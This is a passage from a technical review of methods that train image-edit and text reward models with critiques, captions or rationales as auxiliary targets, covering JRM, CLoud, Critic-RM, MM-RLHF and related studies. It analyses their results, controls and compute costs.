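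Averaging over five evaluation seeds doesn't help, because the benchmark images are fixed and a scalar head involves no sampling. Retraining each version three times would be far more informative.

### What captions leave out

Besides lacking evaluation, captions are shorter than critiques, which matters if the text loss sums over tokens, and they have no boxes. Either of the last two differences could explain why captions do worse.

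Captions can also reveal a failure without judging it. Suppose the instruction is to replace a dog with a rabbit and the editor leaves the dog in place. A truthful caption would mention a dog in both images, and a network that learns to predict it must detect that nothing has changed. The scalar head can then use that information to lower the score. Part of the captions' gain may therefore come from implicit information about whether the editor followed the instruction. Description and judgment are easier to separate for visual quality, because a short neutral caption would rarely mention a distorted paw.

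A better control would be a description as long as a critique, with the same boxes but no verdict. If training on these descriptions worked as well as training on the critiques written without the grade, the verdict would add little.

### Why shuffled critiques do harm

With shuffled critiques, accuracy is 10.9 points below the ranking-only baseline on EditReward-Bench and 6.0 points below it on MMRB2. Yang and colleagues infer that JRM's gain doesn't come from arbitrary text or from regularization by language. The result shows that training on text attached to the wrong image hurts accuracy, but that harm could hide a benefit from fluent text.

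Suppose shuffling pairs a flawless edit of a rabbit with a critique that describes a distorted human face, gives box coordinates for an empty corner and justifies a grade of 1. The images contain no information about this text, so the network can generally predict it best by ignoring them and writing an average critique. The text loss then trains the backbone to discard information that the scalar head needs. If the network instead memorizes the false pairings over ten epochs, it needs features that identify individual images, and these may be unrelated to quality.

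GRM's unrelated-text control avoids both effects, but the JRM paper has no comparable test, such as an added loss on ordinary documents or on captioned photographs from pretraining. JRM also has no equivalent of GRM's response text, because its response is an image and the language-model head outputs only text. Having the network repeat the editing instruction would come closest, but that would mostly test copying.

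Preserving the pretrained features could therefore explain some or all of the gain from captions. It less easily explains why critiques beat captions, unless the longer text uses those features more.

### GPT-5 as a teacher

The critiques might also help by passing on a stronger model's judgments, but JRM is unlikely to have beaten the ranking-only baseline just by copying GPT-5's rankings. When GPT-5 scores each edit separately, it is 3.7 points less accurate than that baseline on EditReward-Bench and 3.3 points less accurate on MMRB2.

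A less accurate teacher can still help if its mistakes differ from the student's. Suppose the baseline misses small background changes, and GPT-5 detects them but weighs them poorly against other flaws. The critiques would then train the backbone to detect these changes, while the human preferences would train the scalar head to weigh them correctly.

GPT-5 can probably also see more than its scores reflect. *EditScore* counts a pair as correct only if the better edit gets the higher score, so a tie is an error. GPT-5's accuracy there was 73.0% with scores from 0 to 10 and 76.0% with scores from 0 to 20, as one would expect if coarse scores produce ties. It also did much better on MMRB2 when it saw both edits together, which suggests that its separate scores miss some of what it notices.

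The human grades that GPT-5 had to justify may also have helped by themselves. When Wu and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the human grades instead of ranking pairs, its accuracy on GenAI-Bench, another set of human comparisons, was 49.6%, compared with 64.0% with the ranking loss. Grades alone are evidently a poor substitute for preferences, but this result doesn't show whether they would help as an auxiliary target, as numerical ratings did in SMORM.

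### Effective rank

Yang and colleagues also looked for a change in the hidden states. They ran the ranking-only model and JRM on the same set of edits and collected hidden states from the backbone. A method called singular value decomposition finds the separate directions in which these vectors vary and the strength of the variation in each. Dividing each strength by the total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to one. The effective rank is

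effective rank = e^(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2, because the vectors nearly lie along a line. The exponent is the spectral entropy, which the paper also reports.

| Training text | Effective rank | Spectral entropy | Isotropy | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ranking only) | 46.86 | 3.8472 | 0.0897 | 79.2% |
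| Captions | 78.67 | 4.1023 | 0.1223 | 82.3% |
| JRM | 91.77 | 4.5193 | 0.1199 | 85.1% |

The caption row presumably has an error in either its spectral entropy or its effective rank. In the other two rows, the effective rank equals e raised to the spectral entropy, but for captions this gives 60.5 instead of the listed 78.67. Captions would account for 71% of JRM's increase in effective rank if 78.67 is correct, but only 30% if 60.5 is.

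Yang and colleagues take the higher rank as evidence that joint training keeps the network from relying on a few shallow features. This hypothesis is reasonable, and the ranking-only network does use fewer directions. But a language-model head has to distinguish among many thousands of possible next tokens, which requires hidden states that vary in many ways. A text loss should therefore raise the effective rank whether or not the scalar head uses the extra directions. The score depends on only a few directions, so adding one useful direction can improve it more than adding 40 irrelevant ones.

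Isotropy, which measures how evenly the vectors spread across directions, doesn't follow accuracy, since it is slightly higher for captions than for JRM. The comparison also leaves out the shuffled critiques. If they raised the effective rank while lowering accuracy, a high rank wouldn't be enough for good scores. If they lowered the rank, the hypothesis would look stronger, though rank could still be a by-product of other changes.

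Changing the rank directly would better test whether it affects accuracy. Researchers could remove all but the strongest 47 or so directions from JRM's hidden states and check whether accuracy falls to the baseline's level. They could also raise the rank of a ranking-only model without using text, by penalizing correlated features. A gain in accuracy would suggest that a higher rank helps by itself.

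### Reinforcement learning with JRM

Yang and colleagues tested each reward model by using it to train OmniGen2, an open image-editing model, with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for image generators. They measured the improvement on GEdit-Bench, where OmniGen2 started at 6.42, and on ImgEdit-Bench (which they call ImageEdit-Bench), where it started at 3.44.

| Reward model | GEdit-Bench gain | ImageEdit-Bench gain |
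|---|---|---|
| EditReward | +0.77 | +0.19 |
| Ranking only | +0.82 | +0.23 |
| Shuffled critiques | +0.49 | +0.15 |
| Captions | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| JRM | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| JRM, mean of three runs | +0.95 ± 0.06 | +0.48 ± 0.04 |

Most of the benefit on GEdit-Bench comes from having any reasonable reward model, since the ranking-only version achieves 82% of JRM's improvement. On ImageEdit-Bench, JRM's improvement is about twice the baseline's. Captions account for 39% of JRM's advantage over the baseline on GEdit-Bench and 33% on ImageEdit-Bench. There is no result for critiques written without the grade.

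The last row shows how much the result varied when Yang and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with three random seeds. If the other reward models vary as much, the 0.07 difference between captions and the baseline on GEdit-Bench is within the noise, but JRM's advantage on ImageEdit-Bench is well outside it. The three runs presumably shared one trained copy of JRM, so they measure variation from training the policy, not from training the reward model.

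The paper also compares JRM with GPT-4.1 as the source of rewards. Training with GPT-4.1's rewards improved OmniGen2 by 0.45 on GEdit-Bench and 0.26 on ImageEdit-Bench. Those figures come from *EditScore*, where OmniGen2 started from a lower GEdit-Bench score of 6.28, so the experiments were not identical. With UniRef-Image-Edit, a stronger editor, JRM produced gains of only 0.12 and 0.08, and there is no ranking-only run for comparison.

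These improvements were measured on benchmarks that probably share some of JRM's biases. An AI judge usually scores GEdit-Bench, and Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o in their own evaluation. A reward model trained on GPT-5's critiques could learn GPT models' preferences, and a policy optimized against it would then improve more in a GPT judge's ratings than in people's. The reward model was also trained on graded edits of instructions from both benchmarks. Human comparisons on new instructions would address both problems.

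JRM's score and the GEdit-Bench score rose together during training, so the run shows no obvious over-optimization. Yang and colleagues didn't continue optimizing to find where the two scores would diverge, as was done in the tests on GRM, and they don't show the same curves for the ranking-only baseline.

*EditScore* gives another example of accuracy failing to predict how well a policy learns. It compared a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's scores with one trained on GPT-5's. Their accuracy was nearly equal, at 63.7% and 63.8%, but the first model spread its scores more widely and produced the better policy, by 0.08 points on a GPT-4.1 evaluation. A text loss might change the spread of JRM's scores as well as their accuracy, but the JRM paper doesn't report the spread.

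### Do the written feedback and the score agree?

JRM keeps a working language-model head, so developers can ask it for feedback. Yang and colleagues selected OmniGen2 edits that scored low on VIEScore, a separate AI-based measure of edit quality, then gave JRM's feedback to editing models and asked them to correct the edits. Edits with lower initial scores improved more.

| Initial VIEScore | Edits | Change in VIEScore | Change in JRM's score |
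|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7 | 254 | +0.44 | +0.28 |
| Below 5 | 169 | +1.23 | +0.28 |
| Below 3 | 91 | +2.39 | +0.43 |

They take this as a sign that the language-model head finds real defects and that the scalar head's scores are consistent with its critiques. But retrying the worst results of a random process usually improves them, even without useful feedback. The experiment has no control in which OmniGen2 tried again without feedback.

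The groups also appear to overlap, with the 91 worst edits included in the other two rows. If so, subtraction shows that the 85 edits that started between 5 and 7 lost about 1.1 points on average on VIEScore, the external measure, after following JRM's advice, while JRM's own score for them rose by about 0.3. The same backbone produces the advice and the score, so the scalar head may favor edits that follow its own model's feedback. HAF-RM's scalar head showed a similar preference for text from its own language-model head.

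### Critiques in text reward models

JRM seems to have no text counterpart, though several systems use critiques or human explanations to train reward models for text or for text about images. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a project on models that answer questions about images, is the closest in structure. Its reward model sums a critique loss and a scoring loss with equal weight, much as JRM does. But its scoring head takes the critique as part of its input, so the model must write one before it can score a new response.

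Two recent systems use human explanations only in training, but their models still write evaluations afterwards. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) converts written rationales from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, into checklists. During training, another model rewards the reward model for reasoning that covers the points on the checklist. The paper also reports that if training doesn't reward the final choice, a model may write sound reasoning and then choose an answer that contradicts it. JRM may have a similar problem, since its text loss doesn't directly train the scalar head to agree with the critique.

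*EnGRICH* (2026) extracts general criteria from human critiques and applies them to data that contain only preferences. A separate model uses the criteria to reward good steps in the reasoning. Only the reward model is needed after training, but it still writes a critique before choosing between two responses.

JRM's result may not carry over fully to text. To predict a critique or caption of an edited image, the backbone has to recognize visual details and put them into words. A text response is already in words, so a neutral description of it would probably teach the network less. The evaluative content of critiques could account for more of any gain, or the gain could be smaller overall. *MM-RLHF* already has most of what is needed to test this on text. Moving its scoring position ahead of the critique would let it score without writing one, and its critiques of text answers could serve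 only as training targets.

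## Reward models that write a critique before scoring

JRM generates critiques only during training. In the more common design, the reward model writes a critique of each new response and uses it as input when scoring. For the egg answer B, the words "ten minutes sets the yolk hard" would already be in the sequence when the scalar head computes the score, so the backbone could carry that judgment into the hidden state that the head uses.

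Critiques can help such a model in two ways. Learning to write them may improve the backbone, as it seems to in JRM (the training effect). Reading a critique may also give the scalar head information that the backbone wouldn't extract from the response in a single pass (the reading effect). To separate these effects, researchers would need to score responses with the same kind of network but without a critique.

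### CLoud's three training steps

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) argue in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* that an ordinary reward model has to do all of its reasoning in one pass through the network. Their alternative, CLoud, is built on Llama 3 8B and 70B and keeps the language-model head alongside the scalar head.

For each training prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct picked the better one and wrote a critique of each. The critique prompt included one response at a time and an instruction not to give a numerical score. Unlike JRM's main critiques, these critiques therefore don't have to justify a known label, although the labels and critiques reflect the same model's judgment.

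Training then has three steps:

1. The backbone and language-model head learn to write the large model's critiques.
2. The resulting model writes its own critique of every training response, and these replace the large model's critiques.
3. Ankner and colleagues add a new scalar head and train the whole network on the ranking loss plus λ times the text loss. The score now depends on the prompt, the response and the model's own critique.

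Step 2 is there because the scalar head will only ever see the model's own critiques once the model is in use.

### A loss on text the model already writes

The text loss in step 3 trains the model to predict text that it wrote itself. Ankner and colleagues use this loss to preserve the model's ability to write critiques and to prevent "over-fitting to solely producing reward scores".

A short calculation shows what such a loss can do. If the critiques are random samples from the model at the end of step 1, the average text loss in step 3 is

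text loss = constant + KL divergence of the current model from the step-1 model

where the constant is the entropy of the step-1 model's critiques. Suppose that after "ten minutes sets the yolk" the step-1 model writes "hard" 70% of the time and "firm" 30% of the time. While the network keeps those probabilities, the average loss on that word is 0.61, and no other probabilities would give a lower one. If the ranking loss disturbs the backbone and the probability of "hard" falls to 40%, the loss rises to 0.79.

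On average, the text loss in step 3 doesn't teach the network anything new about responses. It only counteracts changes caused by the ranking loss. Any new evaluative content came from the large model's critiques in step 1. The loss is therefore a regularizer like GRM's, but it preserves the ability to write critiques rather than the general ability to predict text. In practice, each response has only one sampled critique, so the network could also memorize some of the wording.

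Ankner and colleagues didn't test their remark about over-fitting. They tried λ at 3/4, 1 and 5/4, equivalent to α between 0.43 and 0.56, and the best value was 5/4 for the smaller model and 3/4 for the larger one. They report no run with λ = 0. Such a run would also be hard to interpret. Without the text loss the critiques might get worse, so a drop in accuracy could come from over-fitting or from giving the scalar head worse critiques.

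### CLoud's gains, and what happened with better critiques

Ankner and colleagues compared CLoud with ranking-only models on RewardBench and in best-of-16 selection. In the best-of-16 test, Llama-3.1-405B judged the selected responses against those of a 70-billion-parameter chat model on 500 difficult prompts. They also trained a version that skips step 2, so its scalar head learned from the large model's critiques. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

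| Difference in percentage points | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 70B | Best-of-16 win rate, 8B | Best-of-16 win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud over ranking only | +4.65 | +5.84 | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Large model's critiques over CLoud | −5.60 | −3.03 | −3.31 | −1.56 |
| Large model's critiques over ranking only | −0.95 | +2.81 | −1.47 | −0.67 |

In three of the four comparisons, the version trained on the large model's critiques did worse than a model with no critiques, even though those critiques were presumably better than the ones the 8-billion-parameter model could write. This happened because the scalar head learned to rely on a kind of text that it did not receive after training. When a critique in the training data calls an answer wrong, the answer probably is wrong, so the head learns to rely on critiques more than the smaller model's less reliable ones justify.

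Learning from a strong model's critiques should improve the backbone regardless of which model writes the critiques at scoring time, yet the 8-billion-parameter model performed slightly below the baseline. Either this improvement was small or misleading critiques at scoring time cancelled it out.

The gains in best-of-16 selection are much smaller than those on RewardBench. The judge used to measure them also supplied the training labels and the original critiques, so part of the gain could be agreement with that judge's preferences.

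One of the paper's examples suggests that the score doesn't always depend on the critique's conclusion. The problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, and the answer is −2. The rejected response makes a sign error and answers −1. In its critique of that response, the 8-billion-parameter CLoud model describes −1 as "the only valid solution" and then recommends checking the answer, which would have exposed the error. Its critique of the correct response is mostly about the quadratic formula needing more explanation. The correct response still got the higher score, 0.0027 compared with −0.0149. The scalar head takes both the response and the critique as input, so the score may reflect the error even though the critique doesn't identify it. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that small gives the correct response only a 50.4% probability of being preferred,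 so the ranking could also be luck.

### Critic-RM and the selection of critiques

CLoud needs a stronger model to write its first critiques, which a developer with the strongest available model doesn't have. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement. Its system, Critic-RM, starts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which writes ten critiques of each training response, each with a score from 1 to 10.

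A filter then compares these scores with the human labels. People preferred egg answer A to B, so the filter keeps the pair if A's ten scores average 7.4 and B's average 6.1. It would drop the pair if B had the higher average. For the remaining responses, one version of Critic-RM has the model write summaries that combine the ten critiques. The other has the model grade the critiques and keeps the best two.

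CLoud trains the model on an unselected sample of its own critiques. Critic-RM uses human labels to help select the critiques it trains on, so its text loss makes the model more likely to write critiques that agree with people's preferences.

The text weight changes during training. Yu and colleagues found that a model learns to write critiques better from several varied examples, while the ranking loss tends to overfit after more than one pass through the data. They therefore trained for two epochs. In the first, α is 1, so the network learns only to write critiques. In the second,

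α = 1 − 0.9 × (fraction of the epoch completed)

so the weight on critiques falls steadily to 0.1 and the ranking loss takes over. JRM, by contrast, keeps α constant throughout training.

On RewardBench, the ranking-only baseline scored 86.4%, and Critic-RM scored 89.6% with summarized critiques and 90.5% with the best two critiques. These are gains of 3.2 and 4.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative improvements of 3.7% and 4.7%. Most of the gain came from safety questions, one of the four categories, where the model must often decide whether a refusal is right. Accuracy on these rose from 83.8% to about 94%. Critic-RM was slightly worse on ordinary chat questions, where the baseline already scored 98.3%. It also beat the baseline by one to five points on three sets of unfamiliar data.

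Critic-RM also wrote better critiques than the Llama model it started from. On CriticBench, which tests whether a critic can tell correct from flawed reasoning, its F1 score (which balances missed errors against false alarms) was about 88, compared with 81 for the Llama model.

Yu and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately and show the results as plots. Keeping α constant lowered accuracy, as did putting the ranking loss first. A third epoch didn't help. Training without the filter made the model worse, especially on trick questions. But the filter also improved an ordinary reward model, so some of Critic-RM's gain may come from dropping doubtful preference pairs. That requires critiques to be written once for the data, and the reward model never has to write any. The paper doesn't make clear whether the baseline that scored 86.4% was trained on filtered data.

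### Reasons written by people

Both systems learn from critiques that a language model wrote, whereas *MM-RLHF* uses human explanations. More than 50 annotators scored and ranked responses to questions about images and videos and explained their decisions. The reward model started from LLaVA-OV-7B, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, and learned to write the explanations and to score responses.

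*MM-RLHF* uses teacher forcing for the scoring loss, so during training the scalar head reads the reference critique instead of one the model wrote. This is meant to protect the head from the model's poor early critiques. The same arrangement lowered CLoud's accuracy by three to six points, and *MM-RLHF* doesn't report results for training on model-written critiques.

The annotators' reasons were accurate but short and often conversational, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions to add no new judgments. The table compares four versions on a test set of 170 pairs. In the last column, a question counts as correct only if the model ranks every pair of responses to it correctly.

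| Version | Pairs ranked correctly | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring loss only | 75% | 50% |
| Learns the annotators' brief reasons | 79% | 57% |
| Learns the expanded reasons | 85% | 67% |
| Reads the annotators' own reasons when scoring | 93% | 87% |

The paper reports no significant improvement from the brief reasons when it describes its method, but a consistent gain of 5% when it discusses its results. The first account is the safer reading, because a difference of four points on 170 pairs is about seven pairs, and each accuracy has a standard error of about three points. The expanded reasons beat the scoring-only version by about 17 pairs, which is harder to attribute to chance.

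Expansion added length and fluency but, if GPT-4o followed its instructions, no new verdicts. Expansion could have helped by giving the network more text to learn from, or by making the reasons easier to imitate and to read. If the gain came from length, a text loss may be improving the hidden states in some general way. However, the reward model also conditions its score on the critique it writes, so a longer critique gives the scalar head more information.

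The last row is the clearest sign of a reading effect in any of these papers. Accuracy rose by eight points when the annotators' written reasons replaced the model's own critiques, and the training seems to have been the same. This is an upper limit that no working system could reach, because the annotators had also ranked the responses, and a reason such as "misreads the sign in the photo" reveals the ranking. But it shows that the scalar head follows a good critique when it has one.

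Results varied by question type. On long-answer questions, accuracy rose from 70% without critiques to 100% with the expanded reasons. On short-answer questions it fell from 79% to 71%, although it reached 100% when the model was given the annotators' reasons. On safety questions no version exceeded 69%. Each type has only a few dozen pairs, but the short-answer result suggests that the model's own critiques can mislead it when the answer depends on one small visual detail.

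The two 2026 systems that learn from human explanations, *EnGRICH* and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, add to the evidence that good critique content helps a model that reads its own critique. Both write an evaluation before choosing, so they don't show whether good content would help a model that scores without writing a critique.

### Critiques supplied by another model

The reading effect is easier to see in a reward model trained only on a ranking loss, with no loss for predicting text. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) trained such a model in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*. They replaced the language-model head with the usual scalar head and placed a critique from another model after each response. The same outside model generated the critiques for training and testing, which avoids the mismatch that hurt CLoud.

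The experiments used 5,000 preference pairs, six critics and three starting models. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions for the weakest and strongest critics.

| Starting model | No critiques | Critiques by LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Critiques by GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, pretrained only | 54.5% | 43.1% | 75.0% |
| Command 35B, pretrained only | 71.8% | 73.9% | 85.3% |
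| Command R 35B, already tuned on preferences | 90.3% | 74.5% | 87.1% |

Good critiques raise the accuracy of weak models by up to 20 points, and bad ones can lower it. Even GPT-4-Turbo's critiques slightly lowered accuracy on these questions for Command R, which had already learned from a large amount of preference data. A reward model that already judges responses well gains little from a critique and can become less accurate by trusting a poor one. However, these models started from a low baseline. With 5,000 training pairs, most of them scored below 50% on the ordinary chat questions, which is worse than guessing.

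Ye and colleagues estimate that one preference pair with high-quality critiques is worth about 40 without, because a model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4-Turbo's critiques beat one trained on 200,000 plain pairs. But the first model also received a GPT-4-Turbo critique of every test response, so a developer who saves on labels this way must pay for one each time the reward model scores a response. The estimate leaves out this cost. With critiques from a weaker model, Command R+, the advantage had almost disappeared by 200,000 pairs.

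To test whether the reward model was merely copying the critic's opinion, they also had Command R+ grade the responses itself from 0 to 10. It ranked only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs correctly, or 36.9% if it wrote a critique first. Reward models that read its critiques ranked at least 70% correctly with either pretrained model. But guessing would get about half of the pairs right, so the 6.7% probably means that Command R+ gave both responses the same grade in most pairs, which the test counts as a mistake. Its critiques may have contained distinctions that its whole-number grades lost, so this comparison doesn't rule out copying.

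### Judges with no scalar head

Generative reward models, also called LLM judges, write an analysis and then a grade or the name of the better response. They have no scalar head. The maths verifiers that score a solution by the probability of "Yes" fall in between, because their verdict is a word but their score is a continuous number.

A generative judge can work without any preference training, but training helps a lot. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0% on RewardBench when it judged both responses together, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct scored 84.1%. The 70B model with a scalar head and an ordinary ranking loss reached 86.4% without generating any text, and Critic-RM, with the same 70B backbone, reached 90.5%. Current judges are much stronger than these 2024 models, but this ordering is one reason a researcher might want to keep a scalar head and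 its ranking loss.

Choosing the best response also takes more compute when a model judges responses in pairs. A model that scores responses separately needs 16 scores to choose the best of 16, but a pairwise judge needs at least 15 comparisons of two responses each.

### The run that would separate reading from training

Each of these papers tests different critiques, but none of their main experiments has a model that learned to write critiques score without one. Ankner and colleagues vary the source of the training critiques and use at least one critique per score, and up to 16. Yu and colleagues vary the schedule, the number of epochs and the filter in their ablations. The *MM-RLHF* version without critiques never learned to write them, so it is a ranking-only baseline. Ye and colleagues always supply critiques at test time to models that trained with them.

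Deleting the critique when a finished CLoud model scores a response would be an unfair test of whether the backbone learned from critiques. The scalar head was trained on hidden states taken at the end of a critique, and CLoud's accuracy had already dropped when only the critiques' author changed. Low accuracy after deletion could mean that the backbone learned nothing from the critiques, or only that the head was given a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

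A second scalar head would avoid this. It would take the hidden state at the end of the response, before the critique begins, and train on its own ranking loss. One network would then produce both scores, and the gain would split into two parts:

total gain = (score before critique − ranking-only baseline) + (score after critique − score before critique)

The first head's gain over the baseline is the training effect, and the second head's gain over the first is the reading effect. If the baseline got 80%, the first head 82% and the second 86%, a third of the total gain would come from training alone. The first head would add almost no compute, because the backbone has to compute that head's input anyway before it can write the critique. The first head's ranking loss would alter training slightly, which researchers could check by comparing the second head with a normal CLoud model.

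Yu and colleagues came closest to this test when they rebuilt and reran the other methods on the same backbone and preference data. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy with different shares of that data. The third column is Ye and colleagues' method, which takes critiques as input but has no text loss.

| Preference data used | Ranking only | Reads critiques, no text loss | CLoud | Critic-RM, summarized | Critic-RM, best two |
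|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 85.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| 30% | 83.6% | 86.9% | 86.9% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| 100% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 87.6% | 89.6% | 90.5% |

Reading critiques without a text loss recovers between 75% and 109% of CLoud's gain, so most of that gain appears not to need a text loss. A text loss alone might still help, because learning to write critiques could give the network the same information about a response as reading them. In that case, either could produce most of the gain, and having both would add little. The table doesn't include a network that learns to write critiques but scores without one, which is JRM's design and the one that matters most for a fast reward model.

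With all of the data, CLoud's advantage is only 1.2 points in the reruns, compared with 5.84 in the original experiments, which used a backbone of the same size. The original backbone had only been pretrained, while the one in the reruns had already been trained as an assistant. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that critiques help weaker starting models more.

Every critique-based method also gains less as the preference data grows. CLoud's gain falls from 4.4 points to 1.2, and Critic-RM's gain with summarized critiques falls from 6.2 to 3.2. This pattern would appear whether critiques act as a regularizer or supply extra judgments. Critic-RM still gains three to four points with all the data, which suggests that selecting critiques to match human labels provides a benefit that more preference pairs don't.

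### What the critiques cost

Suppose a developer needs to score one million responses, and each prompt and response together total 500 tokens. A scalar reward model reads 500 million tokens and can process all the tokens of one response in parallel. A model that writes a 300-token critique first must also generate 300 million tokens, and it generates the tokens of each critique one at a time.

Generating is slower than reading. If a GPU reads 20,000 tokens a second and generates 2,000 a second across a large batch, the scalar model would need about 7 GPU-hours. The critique-writing model would need the same 7 hours for reading plus 42 for writing, about seven times as much in total. This ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. With 1,000-token critiques it would be about 21, and Jiao and colleagues' published timings for single responses give a ratio of more than 600.

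Critiques used only in training are generated once, at 300 tokens each. A training set with 200,000 critiques contains 60 million tokens, which the same GPU could generate in about 8 hours. Using a stronger model to write the critiques would take more time or money. Critic-RM generates many more tokens because it writes ten candidate critiques for every training response. For 100,000 pairs, that would be 600 million tokens before any summarizing or grading, twice as many as the million scores require.

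Writing several critiques for each response and averaging the scores multiplies the compute again, for little gain. With 32 critiques per response, the version of Critic-RM that keeps the best two rose from 90.5% to 91.0% on RewardBench. At the speeds above, that half-point would take about 1,300 GPU-hours per million responses. Averaging improved CLoud by up to 0.7 points on reasoning questions, with no consistent gain elsewhere. Even on reasoning questions, Ankner and colleagues found a steady gain only for responses of one or two sentences, and accuracy on longer ones fell after eight critiques. In *MM-RLHF*, averaging lowered accuracy because an occasional bad critique spoiled the average.

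Critic-RM's critiques added about ten points on safety questions and nothing on ordinary chat, so a reward model could save compute by writing critiques selectively. It could first score every response without a critique, then write critiques only where the leading responses have close scores. If it wrote critiques for a fifth of the million responses, writing them would take about 8 GPU-hours instead of 42, and the total would fall from 49 to about 15.

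None of the four systems works this way, and there are two obstacles to adapting them. Scores given before and after a critique wouldn't share a zero point, because the ranking loss fixes only the differences between scores. A response scored with a critique might score higher or lower than one scored without a critique for that reason alone, so the model would have to write critiques either for all the responses to a prompt or for none. The system would also need a scalar head that ranks responses well without a critique and indicates when its ranking is doubtful. Training-only critiques might supply such a head, but only if the training effect is large enough without the reading effect.

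## Explanations as extra training targets in classifiers and agents

The critique-writing systems don't show whether learning to write critiques helps a network that then scores without writing one. Outside reward modeling, researchers have tried this kind of training on image classifiers, game-playing agents and question-answering models, in some cases with controls that JRM lacks. The main loss in these studies trains the network to produce a correct label or a rewarded action. A second loss trains it to generate text about the example, often called a rationale, but the network can answer without generating that text.

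### Descriptions for image classifiers

In *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) trained networks to recognize a new visual concept from very few images. In their ShapeWorld task, the network sees four pictures of a spatial relation between two shapes and decides whether another picture fits. In their Birds task, it sees one photograph of each of five unfamiliar species and sorts new photographs among them. The network turns each image into a vector and averages the vectors for a concept. During training, a small decoder learns to describe the concept in words from that average. Mu and colleagues discarded the decoder before testing.

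The text loss raised accuracy from 60.6% to 67.3% on ShapeWorld and from 58.0% to 61.2% on Birds. Preserving pretrained features can't explain these gains. For ShapeWorld, Mu and colleagues froze a pretrained image network and trained only two layers on top of it, and for Birds they trained the network from random weights. The gains were larger when they trained ShapeWorld networks from random weights, at 12.3 points for a four-layer network and 10.0 for an 18-layer one.

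They also compared their method with an earlier one, L3, which writes a description at test time and classifies from it. L3 reached 66.6% on ShapeWorld, about the same as the training-only method, but only 54.0% on Birds, which is worse than using no language at all. Some of its bird descriptions contained factual errors. In both tasks, the whole gain therefore came from using language during training, and reading the descriptions at test time added nothing. CLoud's scalar head has an advantage over L3 because it can use the response as well as the critique.

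In one control, Mu and colleagues scrambled the words within each description, which made little difference on ShapeWorld but mattered on Birds. In another, they gave each task a description from a different task. The Birds network then performed about as well as the baseline, while the ShapeWorld network did worse.

### Explanations for game-playing agents

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) trains reinforcement learning agents in a simulated room with four objects. One object is unique in a single respect, such as its texture, and choosing it earns a reward. During training, the agent also predicts two kinds of text. Property explanations describe the object in front of it, as in "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". Reward explanations give the reason for a choice's outcome, as in "Correct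 because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agents had no prior knowledge of language, and the evaluation did not use it.

In a two-dimensional room, agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents trained without them. In a three-dimensional room, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%, and guessing among the four objects would give 25%.

Another experiment resembles the illustration of length and accuracy, in which two features always agree during training. The correct object was always unique in color, shape and texture during training, but in testing each of these features was unique to a different object. Agents trained without explanations chose the uniquely colored object 55% of the time and the uniquely textured one 15% of the time. Agents whose explanations mentioned only texture chose the uniquely textured object 86% of the time.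 Both groups received the same rewards, so the content of the explanations determined which feature the agents relied on. Researchers could run the same test on a reward model, using training pairs in which the better response is always both longer and more accurate, and critiques that mention only accuracy.

The controls also favor content:

- **Text about the wrong room.** Explanations drawn at random from all possible rooms gave no benefit in any experiment. Lampinen and colleagues included them to check whether predicting any structured text acts as a regularizer.
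- **Text that ignores the agent's behavior.** Explanations that fit the room but not the agent's actions eventually worked about as well in the simple task, but the agents learned much more slowly. In a harder task, where agents had to experiment to find out which property mattered, these explanations produced no learning.
- **A text-free auxiliary loss.** All the agents in the two-dimensional room also learned to reconstruct the image they saw. Reconstruction uses far more information than a short sentence, yet it didn't solve the task without explanations, and removing it did little harm when explanations were present.
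- **Explanations as inputs.** Giving agents the explanations to read didn't help, and agents that both read and predicted them did worse than agents that only predicted them.

Property explanations resemble the neutral captions used in JRM's controls, and reward explanations resemble critiques. In the three-dimensional room, property explanations alone worked about as well as both kinds together, while reward explanations alone worked less well. In the hardest version of the experimenting task, agents learned nothing without reward explanations. So whether description was enough depended on the task. The property explanations weren't neutral, though, because they named exactly the properties that could matter.

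### Rationales for language models

Language models are a closer match to reward models, since they start from pretrained weights. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, write rationales for questions, then trained T5 models with as few as 220 million parameters on

total loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss

A tag at the start of the input determines whether the small model produces the label or the rationale. The label and the rationale are separate target sequences, as in the maths verifiers. At test time, the model produces only the label.

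The table gives the accuracy of the 220-million-parameter model when trained on all the data. The tasks are e-SNLI and ANLI (whether one sentence follows from another), CQA (commonsense questions) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems).

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Labels, plus rationales from a 20-billion-parameter model | 89.1% | 48.2% | 63.3% | 63.0% |
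| Labels, plus rationales from PaLM | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |
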